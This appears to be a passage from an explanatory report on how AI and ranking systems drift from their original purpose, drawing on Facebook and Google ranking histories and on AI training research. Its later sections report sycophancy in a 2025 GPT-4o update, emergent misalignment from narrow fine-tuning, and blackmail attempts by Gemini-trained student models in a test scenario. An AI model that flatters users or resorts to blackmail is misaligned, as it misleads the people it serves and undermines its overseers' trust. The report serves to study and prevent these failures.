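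Some of the departures were only long breaks. *Myth* (2024), which questions whether losing core developers is critical, cites a study of 18 open-source projects. Every core developer in the study took at least one break, and those who left had a 35 to 55 percent chance of returning.

Recovery in this sense means that someone is again writing much of the code. It doesn't show that the new maintainers know the original reasons, or that the project still has its old purpose. About half of the surveyed developers took over because they were using the software themselves, and what they wanted from it may differ from what its founders wanted. This can be healthy for an open-source library, since it is meant to serve its users. The customers of an airline's assistant can't maintain it themselves, and whoever inherits it will probably work to the airline's current targets.

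### People who stay but stop following

Understanding can also disappear even if nobody leaves. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two kinds of debt to technical debt, which is the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. Cognitive debt is the loss of shared understanding of a system among the people responsible for it. Intent debt is the lack of written reasons, goals and constraints that explain why the system is as it is.

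A system can have one debt without the others. A team may be unable to explain its well-organised program. Another team may understand its program perfectly but have written nothing down, so it has intent debt but no cognitive debt until its members leave. Storey expects the debts to worsen one another, because when reasons aren't written down, newcomers misunderstand the system, make poor changes and leave the code harder to understand. In this model, the team as a whole must understand enough to change the system safely, but no one person has to understand everything.

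Storey thinks AI could reduce technical debt by cleaning up the code while the other two debts grow. Writing code by hand, even badly, forces a developer to build some understanding of it, but accepting generated code may not.

The article proposes a model and reports no new measurements. Its main illustration is a team of students in an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, even simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey met them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The evidence is their teacher's description of one team, with no comparison team and no test of what anyone understood. Storey presented the same team in an earlier blog post as a case of cognitive debt alone, and the article adds that the students had also failed to record their reasons.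 Both accounts may be right, but the example can't show that the two debts are separate because it fits either diagnosis.

Many practitioners recognise the problem. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions, and found repeated accounts of lost understanding hidden by working code and passing tests. The review is weak evidence of how common this is, because it deliberately reports no frequencies and, as its authors note, many of the accounts respond to Storey's post. Storey is a co-author of the review, which excluded accounts that merely restated the post.

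In a follow-up post, Storey reports a more sceptical view, held by Michael Würsch and others, that cognitive debt is just poor engineering discipline, which clear specifications and rigorous reviews should prevent. Storey agrees in principle but replies that AI makes code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to hold themselves back. That reply depends on whether developers understand less of the code when AI writes it.

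### Experiments on AI-written code

Oertel and colleagues tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers could find errors in familiar and unfamiliar code. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third task. The experimenters then planted errors in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in code they had written alone, 80 percent in code they had produced with the chatbot, and 66.9 percent in the unfamiliar code. After statistical adjustment, each error took about 33, 42 and 87 seconds to find, respectively. The gap between the first two only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043).

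The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added about half a minute to the search for errors, though participants also missed more errors. That looks worthwhile, but each task required only a single method, and the test came in the same session. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, against 34 percent in the chatbot-assisted code. Some of the advantage of working without the chatbot therefore came from memory, which might not last until the code needed changing a year later.

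Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found larger differences. They had 54 computer science students build a game resembling tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets, so both groups had some help from AI. The students then answered questions about their own code, with these average scores:

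| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The last row complicates the paper's conclusion that agents harm understanding, because predicting the effect of a change is what a maintainer most needs to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that the agent's users understood how the website behaved but not its code. Both groups of students also had to add features without the agent, and they did about equally well. The agent's users started from more complete code but understood it less, and in the statistical analysis these two effects roughly cancelled out.

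*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in work on existing code. Fifteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. They performed much better with Copilot but showed no significant gain in understanding, even though they had already spent half an hour in the same code by the second round. Students with a better understanding checked the code after writing it far more often than the others.

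How people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 52 developers by Shen and Tamkin. Those who had AI help during a learning task scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI, and those who delegated the work to it scored lowest. However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores, mainly for people who had asked it to explain concepts.

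These experiments support part of Storey's argument about individuals. They don't test whether a team loses its shared understanding over months or years, and they provide almost no evidence about forgotten reasons. In the question about what a piece of code is for, a correct answer was that it keeps the displayed board consistent with the stored one, which describes the code's role within the program. The students already knew why the program existed because they had just read the assignment.

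### What AI can and cannot read from the code

Some practitioners in the debates Storey describes think that people may not need to remember how a codebase works if AI can read all of it and explain it on request. In their view, a team should decide what to change next and reconstruct whatever it needs to know. There is evidence that AI explanations help. According to *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025), programmers answered 90.2 percent of questions about newly generated code correctly with Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to the code, against 65 percent with an ordinary chatbot. Other tools already write documentation for entire codebases. Current models are also much more capable than GPT-4.1, the model used for both the agent and the chatbot in the tic-tac-toe experiment.

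The reply is strong for questions about what ordinary code does. An AI model can trace which functions call which, find everything that depends on a setting, and predict the effect of a change. A developer can then check the prediction by running the program. Naur's group B would probably have benefited from an assistant that pointed out the facilities the group was about to ignore.

The reasons for a design are harder to recover, as Storey (2026) found while building a tool for recording them. *Cognitive Tours* describes an evening of AI-assisted work that produced more than 20 sets of changes, including a separate website and database for each student team in a course. The next day, an AI tool compared the changes with the project's records and found that this decision contradicted an earlier one still marked as accepted. A new collaborator reading the records would have learned the opposite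 of what the code did. The tool then asked Storey for the reason. Separate databases were a stopgap that was quick to deploy, and a single shared one should replace them later. A later developer with only the code could reasonably have guessed that the databases were separate to protect the students' privacy, and might have kept them separate for that reason.

The airline's assistant raises the same difficulty. A model reading its code could find the step that hands refunds to a human. That step might be there to prevent fraud, because the payment system once lacked a suitable connection, or because a manager wanted fewer refunds. The code could be identical in all three cases, but whether the step should be removed would depend on why it was added.

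The reason for a design choice sometimes survives in a comment, a test or the note attached to a change, and AI can probably find it faster than a person. If nobody recorded the reason, even a better model can only guess more accurately. The code usually won't show which alternatives the developers rejected, whether they meant a solution to be temporary, or whether the legal advice behind it still applies.

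People can ask former colleagues what they were trying to do, though former colleagues can misremember. If an agent chose the design and the developer accepted it without asking why, no colleague may ever have known the reason, and the only record may be an old chat transcript.

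## What do search and feed-ranking systems show after a decade of additions?

Search engines and social media feeds provide the closest evidence on how an AI system's objective changes as components accumulate. They combine learned models with hand-written rules, and companies have added to both for many years. Google's search engine, for example, still uses a click signal that dates from about 2005. Outsiders know these systems mostly through leaked documents, court exhibits and the companies' own announcements, so the record has gaps, and many of the people who supplied it had a stake in what it showed.

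### Why learned parts are harder to trace than ordinary code

In ordinary code, an engineer can find what depends on a function by running a program that lists every place that calls it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* why dependencies are much harder to trace when a system learns its behaviour from data. They all worked at Google, and the paper draws on their experience of running such systems. It contains no measurements, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

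The most basic problem is entanglement. A learned ranking model uses many numeric signals, such as an article's length or average rating. Training sets a weight for each signal, and the weights depend on one another. Suppose the airline's assistant ranks help articles by length and rating, and the airline adds a third signal for how often customers click on each article. Retraining may reduce the weight on length, even though nobody changed that signal. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they apply it to training data and learning settings as well as signals. Entanglement undermines traceability because a note explaining why the airline added the length signal can remain accurate after the signal has stopped having the effect described.

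Correction cascades start when a team has a model for one problem, needs a solution to a slightly different one, and takes the shortcut of training a small second model to correct the first one's output. Later, someone trains a third model to correct the second. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the later models learned to offset errors that it no longer makes. This gives engineers a good reason to leave the first model alone, whatever its original purpose was.

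Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owners. If the airline's marketing department reads the assistant's urgency scores from a log file to decide who gets a discount, engineers who adjust those scores also change who gets discounts, and they may never find out. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers and suggest preventing them with access restrictions.

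Feedback loops make the history even harder to reconstruct. In a direct loop, a model influences the data that will later train it. For example, an assistant that mostly offers vouchers will collect mostly customers' responses to vouchers. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through people's behaviour. One might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews, so improving either one changes which of the other's selections visitors click on. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect when they develop slowly.

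Old signals also tend to stay in the system. A newer signal may make an old one redundant without anyone noticing, or a team in a hurry may add a bundle of signals because the bundle helped on average. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing a system with each signal removed in turn to identify the ones that no longer contribute. This test is less reliable for finding which additions changed a system's priorities.

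### A worked example

A typical social media feed ranks posts mainly by a weighted sum of predictions, such as how likely someone is to click on a post. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), the full formula often has hundreds of further terms or adjustments.

Suppose the airline's assistant has two candidate answers for a customer whose flight was cancelled. Answer A explains how to claim a refund and answer B offers a voucher. The assistant originally ranked answers only by usefulness, as judged by the airline's experts. Over two years, the engineers added signals for brevity, for customers' ratings of similar answers, and for how quickly similar conversations ended:

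score = usefulness + 0.15 · brevity + 0.15 · rating + 0.15 · speed

Answer A has a usefulness of 0.80 and signals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Answer B has a usefulness of 0.60 and signals of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Added signals in use | A (refund) | B (voucher) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.600 | A |
| Brevity | 0.830 | 0.705 | A |
| Rating | 0.845 | 0.720 | A |
| Speed | 0.830 | 0.705 | A |
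| Brevity and rating | 0.875 | 0.825 | A |
| Brevity and speed | 0.860 | 0.810 | A |
| Rating and speed | 0.875 | 0.825 | A |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.930 | B |

Each signal closes 0.075 of the original gap of 0.20. If three teams each test their own signal against the original system, all three will correctly report that the refund still comes first. If they add the signals one after another, the last test will reveal the switch, but the engineers will probably blame the last signal, which contributed no more than either of the others.

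Removing signals one at a time also gives confusing results. Removing any one of the three puts the refund back on top, so each looks fully responsible. If a fourth signal had the same values as brevity, the voucher would lead by 0.10 and would still lead by 0.025 after any one signal was removed, so none would look responsible. The engineers would have to remove two at once to change the result, and the number of pairs to test rises from six with four signals to 4,950 with a hundred.

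The numbers are invented, and the example is easier than a real case because the weights stay fixed. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and said it suspected a similar cause, a combination of changes that had each looked promising individually.

### Facebook's changing goals

Facebook has changed what its feed optimises several times, often to correct the effects of the previous choice. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the ranking at first favoured updates from friends, then shifted toward likes and clicks in the early 2010s. Funny pictures collected likes more easily than a thoughtful article about the conflict in Ukraine, and feeds filled with what the NZ Herald called the social media equivalent of junk food. Facebook then promoted professional news media to counter clickbait. In June 2015, the company said it would also consider how long people spent on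 a post, since they don't always like or comment on what matters to them (Yu and Tas, 2015, *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*).

The largest of these changes came in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told product managers to change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the new measure, "meaningful social interactions", from internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how the people involved were connected. Facebook had surveyed its users about such values, and according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, many of them put a low value on having their posts reshared. Reshares still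 earned at least five points.

Zuckerberg's public reason was well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to each other, and he said he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. The documents also show a business reason, the decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Both reasons may have been sincere, and some results fitted both, since time on the platform fell as predicted and the decline in comments slowed. But the new measure had two purposes, with no rule for choosing between them.

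In 2020, Facebook's interactions measure came into conflict with its integrity team's work to reduce harmful content. Researchers at the company had found that one part of the ranking formula, which rewarded posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, also spread false content. The company removed that part for health and civic topics. When the integrity team proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a team leader's memo, would not launch the change if it materially reduced the interactions measure. The measure had begun as a stand-in for people's well-being, and the company was now using it to judge a proposal for improving the feed.

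### Reactions, demotions and the people who adapted

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, use the same documents to trace the history of a single ranking weight. Facebook had introduced five emoji reactions besides the like ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"). From 2017, it counted each of them as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and signalled a stronger response. One employee asked at the time whether this would make the feed more controversial than agreeable (also reported by Nieman Lab, 2021).

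In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of each of its five reactions to four likes. The following year, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Employees proposed several times in 2019 to lower the weights of some reactions, but managers did not want to distinguish between emotions. In 2020, Facebook reduced each reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change.

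Facebook's demotions show how two parts of a system can defeat each other while both work as designed. When Facebook's models judged a post harmful, the system cut its score by 50 to 90 percent, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. This was enough for an average post, which scored a few hundred points. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. After a 90 percent cut, such a post would still have 100 million points and stay at the top of the feed. Boosts could make live video count up to 600 times as much as other posts, and until 2020 a comment containing only a full stop was worth 15 likes.

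Publishers and politicians adapted to the ranking too, which created a feedback loop outside Facebook's code. In a 2019 internal report that Hagey and Horwitz quote, a Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to go from 50 percent negative posts to 80 percent. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone, and political posts also turn negative for other reasons. But if the estimate is roughly right, the same formula was ranking more hostile posts than its designers had studied.

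Facebook's executives disputed the broader conclusions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. A spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions.

Some of the criticism targeted the press. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Washington Post's headline on Merrill and Oremus's article implied that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when "love" had the same weight. The complaint is fair, though the article's opening says that the weight applied to all emoji reactions. Techdirt also writes that only "angry" fell to four likes in 2018, which contradicts the Post's account. In Newton's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the integrity team warns that most of the leaked papers are posts and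 comment threads, in which any employee could write about anything, sometimes with little knowledge of it. One employee's alarm is therefore weak evidence of what the company knew, although the recorded weights and experimental results are stronger evidence.

Only part of this history counts as objective drift. The 2018 goal was a deliberate change of purpose that managers chose openly. Nobody seems to have decided in 2017 that the feed should favour angry posts; that effect resulted from a decision about emoji in general. By the end of 2019, though, the company had measured the effect and turned down several proposals to reduce it, so from then on it was a known drawback that managers had accepted.

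Journalists were also able to reconstruct the reasons behind the weights years later. But Facebook lacked an easy way to see how the weights worked together. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform was so complex that the company did not understand how the 2018 change might backfire. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes a document in which an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that had explained why a given post ranked where it did.

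Facebook's stated objective has continued to change. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) explains that the system combines many models' predictions into one score for long-term value to the user, and that the company checks this by asking people whether posts were worth their time. Meta, Facebook's parent company, more recently described a feed that also recommends posts from people the user may not know. This is a considerable change from the 2018 focus on friends and family, but the company announced it.

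### Google's search signals

Google's ranking also grew by addition, but its engineers describe much more effort to keep the parts understandable. The details became public through the US government's antitrust case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) records that the search engine uses over 100 raw signals, which it combines into a smaller number of top-level signals:

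top-level signal = w₁ · log(s₁) + w₂ · log(s₂) + …

Here s₁ and s₂ are raw signals and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. The engineers design signals to affect the ranking monotonically, so increasing one always moves a page in the same direction. A signal that helped a page up to some level and then hurt it would be harder to reason about.

During the call, Nayak typed in a query and opened an internal debugger. It showed how the system had expanded the query and listed each result's total score and its score on every top-level signal. Engineers can also compare any two results signal by signal. A tool like this would have shown that the three added signals gave the airline's voucher answer 0.105, 0.120 and 0.105, and its refund answer 0.030, 0.045 and 0.030. An engineer could have seen at once that the added signals together outweighed usefulness. But someone would have had to suspect that pair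 of answers first, and the table would not have shown why the airline wanted conversations to end quickly.

Another Google engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, said that almost every signal other than the learned signals RankBrain and DeepRank is hand-crafted, because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). This hand-crafting is partly automated. For most signals, engineers use a standard statistical method to fit a curve to data on page content, clicks and human ratings, and set the thresholds themselves. Kim considered Microsoft's more complex learned systems hard to repair, but he was describing a competitor's product from outside.

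Google began relying more on machine learning in 2015, but it added learned models to its older ranking system rather than replacing it. Nayak testified that turning everything over to deep learning would be "risky" (Fortune, 2023). According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Google first retrieves tens of thousands of pages, then uses mostly traditional signals to cut these to a few hundred. Learned models then adjust the scores of the remaining pages. One learned model also helps with retrieval, but the older layers still largely determine which pages the newer ones can rescore. A preference built into an early layer could therefore persist through repeated improvements to the later ones.

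Google also retires signals when better ones replace them, when they perform badly, or when changes in the web make them less effective. Most of the organisations in Wnuk and colleagues' survey had no process for removing obsolete requirements. In 2017, after a series of experiments, Google cut the history of user clicks behind Navboost, a signal from about 2005, from 18 months to 13.

Engineers also found and fixed at least one feedback loop. An early signal compared how often people clicked on a link with how often they saw it, but people click more on links at the top. An engineer corrected the signal for position, because it would otherwise have kept boosting pages for the position it had already given them.

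Google may rely on employees' memories for the reasons behind some of its signals. Kim recalled starting the page-quality team 17 years earlier, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to fill the web with text. Someone who knows this history can ask whether a given quality signal is still needed.

These accounts come from litigation, so they warrant some skepticism. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* reports that the notes of both calls were exhibits in the remedies hearing, which could have led to Google having to share data with competitors. Google's lawyers took part in the calls, and the notes repeatedly stress how easily a rival could copy the signals. Describing the signals as simple and well understood suited Google's case. Nayak's trial testimony is somewhat stronger evidence because the government's lawyers could cross-examine him, but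 they were interested in competition, so they had little reason to ask whether the search engine still served its original purpose.

Even if the descriptions are accurate, they may soon be out of date. By January 2025, Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with large language models in a more prominent role. Kim mentioned an attempt to break one such model's signals into components that engineers can inspect, though he did not know the details.

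### How long anyone has watched

No study seems to have tracked one ranking system's objective over several years by running the same test cases on successive versions. Outside researchers can rarely do this because companies don't publish old versions or, in Facebook's case, the weights. The closest outside audit is *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, in which Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) analyzed 11 months of snapshots from a popular feed on Reddit. They found that comments and recent activity helped posts climb the feed and stay there. This describes the system's priorities during those months but doesn't show how they had changed since Reddit adopted engagement-based ranking in 2021.

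Companies can run much longer comparisons. Twitter, which has since become X and rewritten its feed, began keeping some users on a chronological feed in 2016. A 2022 paper cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* found that these users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. That figure measures the effect of having a ranking algorithm at all. To detect drift, Twitter would have needed to compare which posts the two groups saw each year.

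Such a comparison would still have a weak baseline. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a study of Twitter's ranking, notes that the algorithm influences what people post and whom they follow, which determines what appears in a chronological feed. If the ranking had come to favour anger over the years, some of that anger would have appeared in chronological feeds too.

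## How do successive rounds of training change what a model pursues?

When Facebook set the weight of angry reactions to zero, the next feed could already look different, because a ranking formula applies its weights every time someone opens a feed. Training a language model also uses weighted scores, but only while the model is learning. What it learns from a reward stays in the model after the developers drop that reward, and a later model may learn it again from the first one's output.

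OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company prepares models for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Separate signals may measure correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer. Which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them shape the finished model's behavior, and the company keeps trying new signals.

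Suppose the airline trains its assistant with one reward for correct settlements and another for customers' ratings. Both rewards change the same weights in the model. An engineer who later examines a voucher offer can't look up how much each reward contributed to it, whereas Google's search debugger shows engineers how much each signal contributed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. For each update, engineers often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in one model. The candidate changes for the April 2025 update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

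One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

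The evaluations before launch generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy either, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few testers' impressions and launched the model.

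The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also the basis of the new reward. If training on users' approval was making the model worse, the test would tend to count the problem as an improvement. The testers' vague complaint was more useful because they knew the Model Spec well and could compare the model with it.

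OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Confirming it would require retraining the model with different combinations of the changes and measuring sycophancy in each version, and OpenAI reported no such results. The explanation fits the earlier voucher example, where three individually harmless signals together reversed a ranking. The case also fits most of the definition of objective drift, because nobody at OpenAI had decided that the model should flatter people. But the change happened in one update, and OpenAI still had the previous version and a written objective to judge the new one against. A company that made the same changes one at a time over three years might never see a sudden difference between two versions. OpenAI also admitted that it had given too little detail about the changes in its release notes, and that it had not announced the update in advance because it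 expected a fairly subtle effect.

### OpenAI's goblins

The second OpenAI case developed over several models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing use of goblins, gremlins and similar creatures as metaphors.

The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to check for it too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

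The habit grew much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. Nerdy's system prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

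The prompt explained some of this, but the habit had grown from one release to the next, so the investigators suspected the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures. Its designers had wanted to encourage playfulness and didn't know they were also rewarding mentions of goblins.

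OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit had spread, the investigators tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The rate without the prompt started much lower, so its absolute increase was small, but the training had clearly affected responses the reward was never meant to cover.

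Supervised fine-tuning could then pass the habit on. Developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for further training, so its mentions of goblins can end up in the training data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many such examples, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

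OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins. That instruction is a small case of accretion. It compensates for a flaw in one model, much as a correction cascade does, and it may stay there after a later model has lost the flaw. A developer who hasn't read OpenAI's explanation might not know why the instruction is there.

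Mentioning goblins is a stylistic habit, and it would be a stretch to say that GPT-5.5 pursued goblins. The case matters because the habit began with a reward for one personality, then spread into general behaviour and then into the next model's training data. A habit with worse consequences could spread the same way, and it might be much harder to trace. The investigators could count a rare word across models and search for it in training data. If the airline's assistant became slightly less likely to mention refunds, there would be no single word to search for.

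The evidence for how the habit began is stronger than the evidence for why it persisted. The comparison of rewards covers many datasets and points to one signal. OpenAI also showed that the words were in the fine-tuning data, but it did not compare GPT-5.5 with a version trained without them, so it is unknown how much this feedback loop contributed.

### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI reconstructed both cases afterwards, but in an experiment researchers can train a model on a narrow set of examples and measure what else changes. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025. They fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as code with security holes, and the models also began to misbehave when answering unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

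The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The paper then tried to repair the model without retraining it, by shifting its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) in a direction linked to honesty in the original model. The honesty score rose to between 74.6 and 79.4 percent, well above the original 56.3, but between 20.8 and 24.2 percent of answers were still misaligned. Someone who checked the repair with only the honesty test would have missed this remaining misalignment.

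Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why narrow fine-tuning harms a model's alignment broadly but unevenly, with some questions affected far more than others. They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning, looking for a version that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. The fine-tuning also shifted the model's activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, which suggests that the narrow lesson and the broad damage are largely the same change.

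Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's activations on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds more widely, a team can't assume that a dataset is safe for this year's model because it did no harm to last year's.

These experiments used deliberately bad examples. An airline that fine-tunes a model on its best-rated conversations is making a much milder change, and the experiments don't show how often ordinary data has such effects. They do show that developers can't infer how broadly a model's behavior will change from the range of topics in its training data.

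Training data that looks harmless can still carry a trait, so reading the data may not protect developers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 work by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model was told to be obsessed with cats and then continued sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trained on these numbers sometimes picked up the obsession. When asked to name its favourite animal, it might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", though its training data never mentioned cats.

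The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Researchers dispute how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Outsiders can't easily check this for the OpenAI models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the attribution is right, full retraining may avoid this problem, but LoRA is popular with companies that adapt someone else's model for customer service.

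### Traits that one model passes to the next

Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied inheritance in models much closer to a commercial product. They first compared the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The finished and earlier versions were very similar on a range of safety tests, so the researchers concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from those two training stages and few from reinforcement learning. They warned against extending the result to other companies' models. The goblins are one reason for caution, since they started with a reward.

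The obvious remedy for an unwanted trait, deleting the fine-tuning examples that show it, often works badly. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up from June 2026, examines why, using three traits of Gemini. The model expresses distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is really 2026, and sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

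The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model that shows none of these traits. They trained copies of the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts, with answers from different teacher models. Students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers doubted the date and attempted blackmail, while those trained on the answers in Olmo's own training data, which other models had written, mostly did neither. Only the answers differed, so these two traits must have come largely through them. The students' distress depended little on which teacher was used.

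The researchers also looked for the answers that caused each trait. For the date, they focused on 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. When Gemini answered these and the Olmo data supplied the rest, the student doubted the date. When the researchers swapped the two sources, it didn't. But when they deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, the student still doubted the date. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Without the deleted examples to learn from, the student behaved in a way that was consistent with the rest of Gemini's answers.

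Blackmail was also easy to introduce. Using Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts in Olmo's data, the ones most likely to contain refusals of harmful requests, raised the rate of blackmail. These prompts made up less than 1 percent of the data, and none was an obvious source of a tendency to blackmail.

Google DeepMind describes the results as preliminary, and some have other possible explanations. Olmo probably avoids blackmail because it is too weak to notice the opportunity. The researchers also don't know which property of the answers carries the traits. They doubt it is the effect Cloud and colleagues found, because that effect is supposed to need a teacher and student with the same starting weights, and this teacher and student had different ones.

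In the case of OpenAI's goblins, filtering out creature words might not have been enough, because playful answers without a single goblin could still have taught the next model the style that goblins were part of. Removing the reward was probably more important. A company that trains each model on its predecessor's output can pass traits down for generations, even if someone checks every example. The company can prevent this by switching to a different teacher model, but the new teacher will have traits of its own.

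### How far deliberate training carries over

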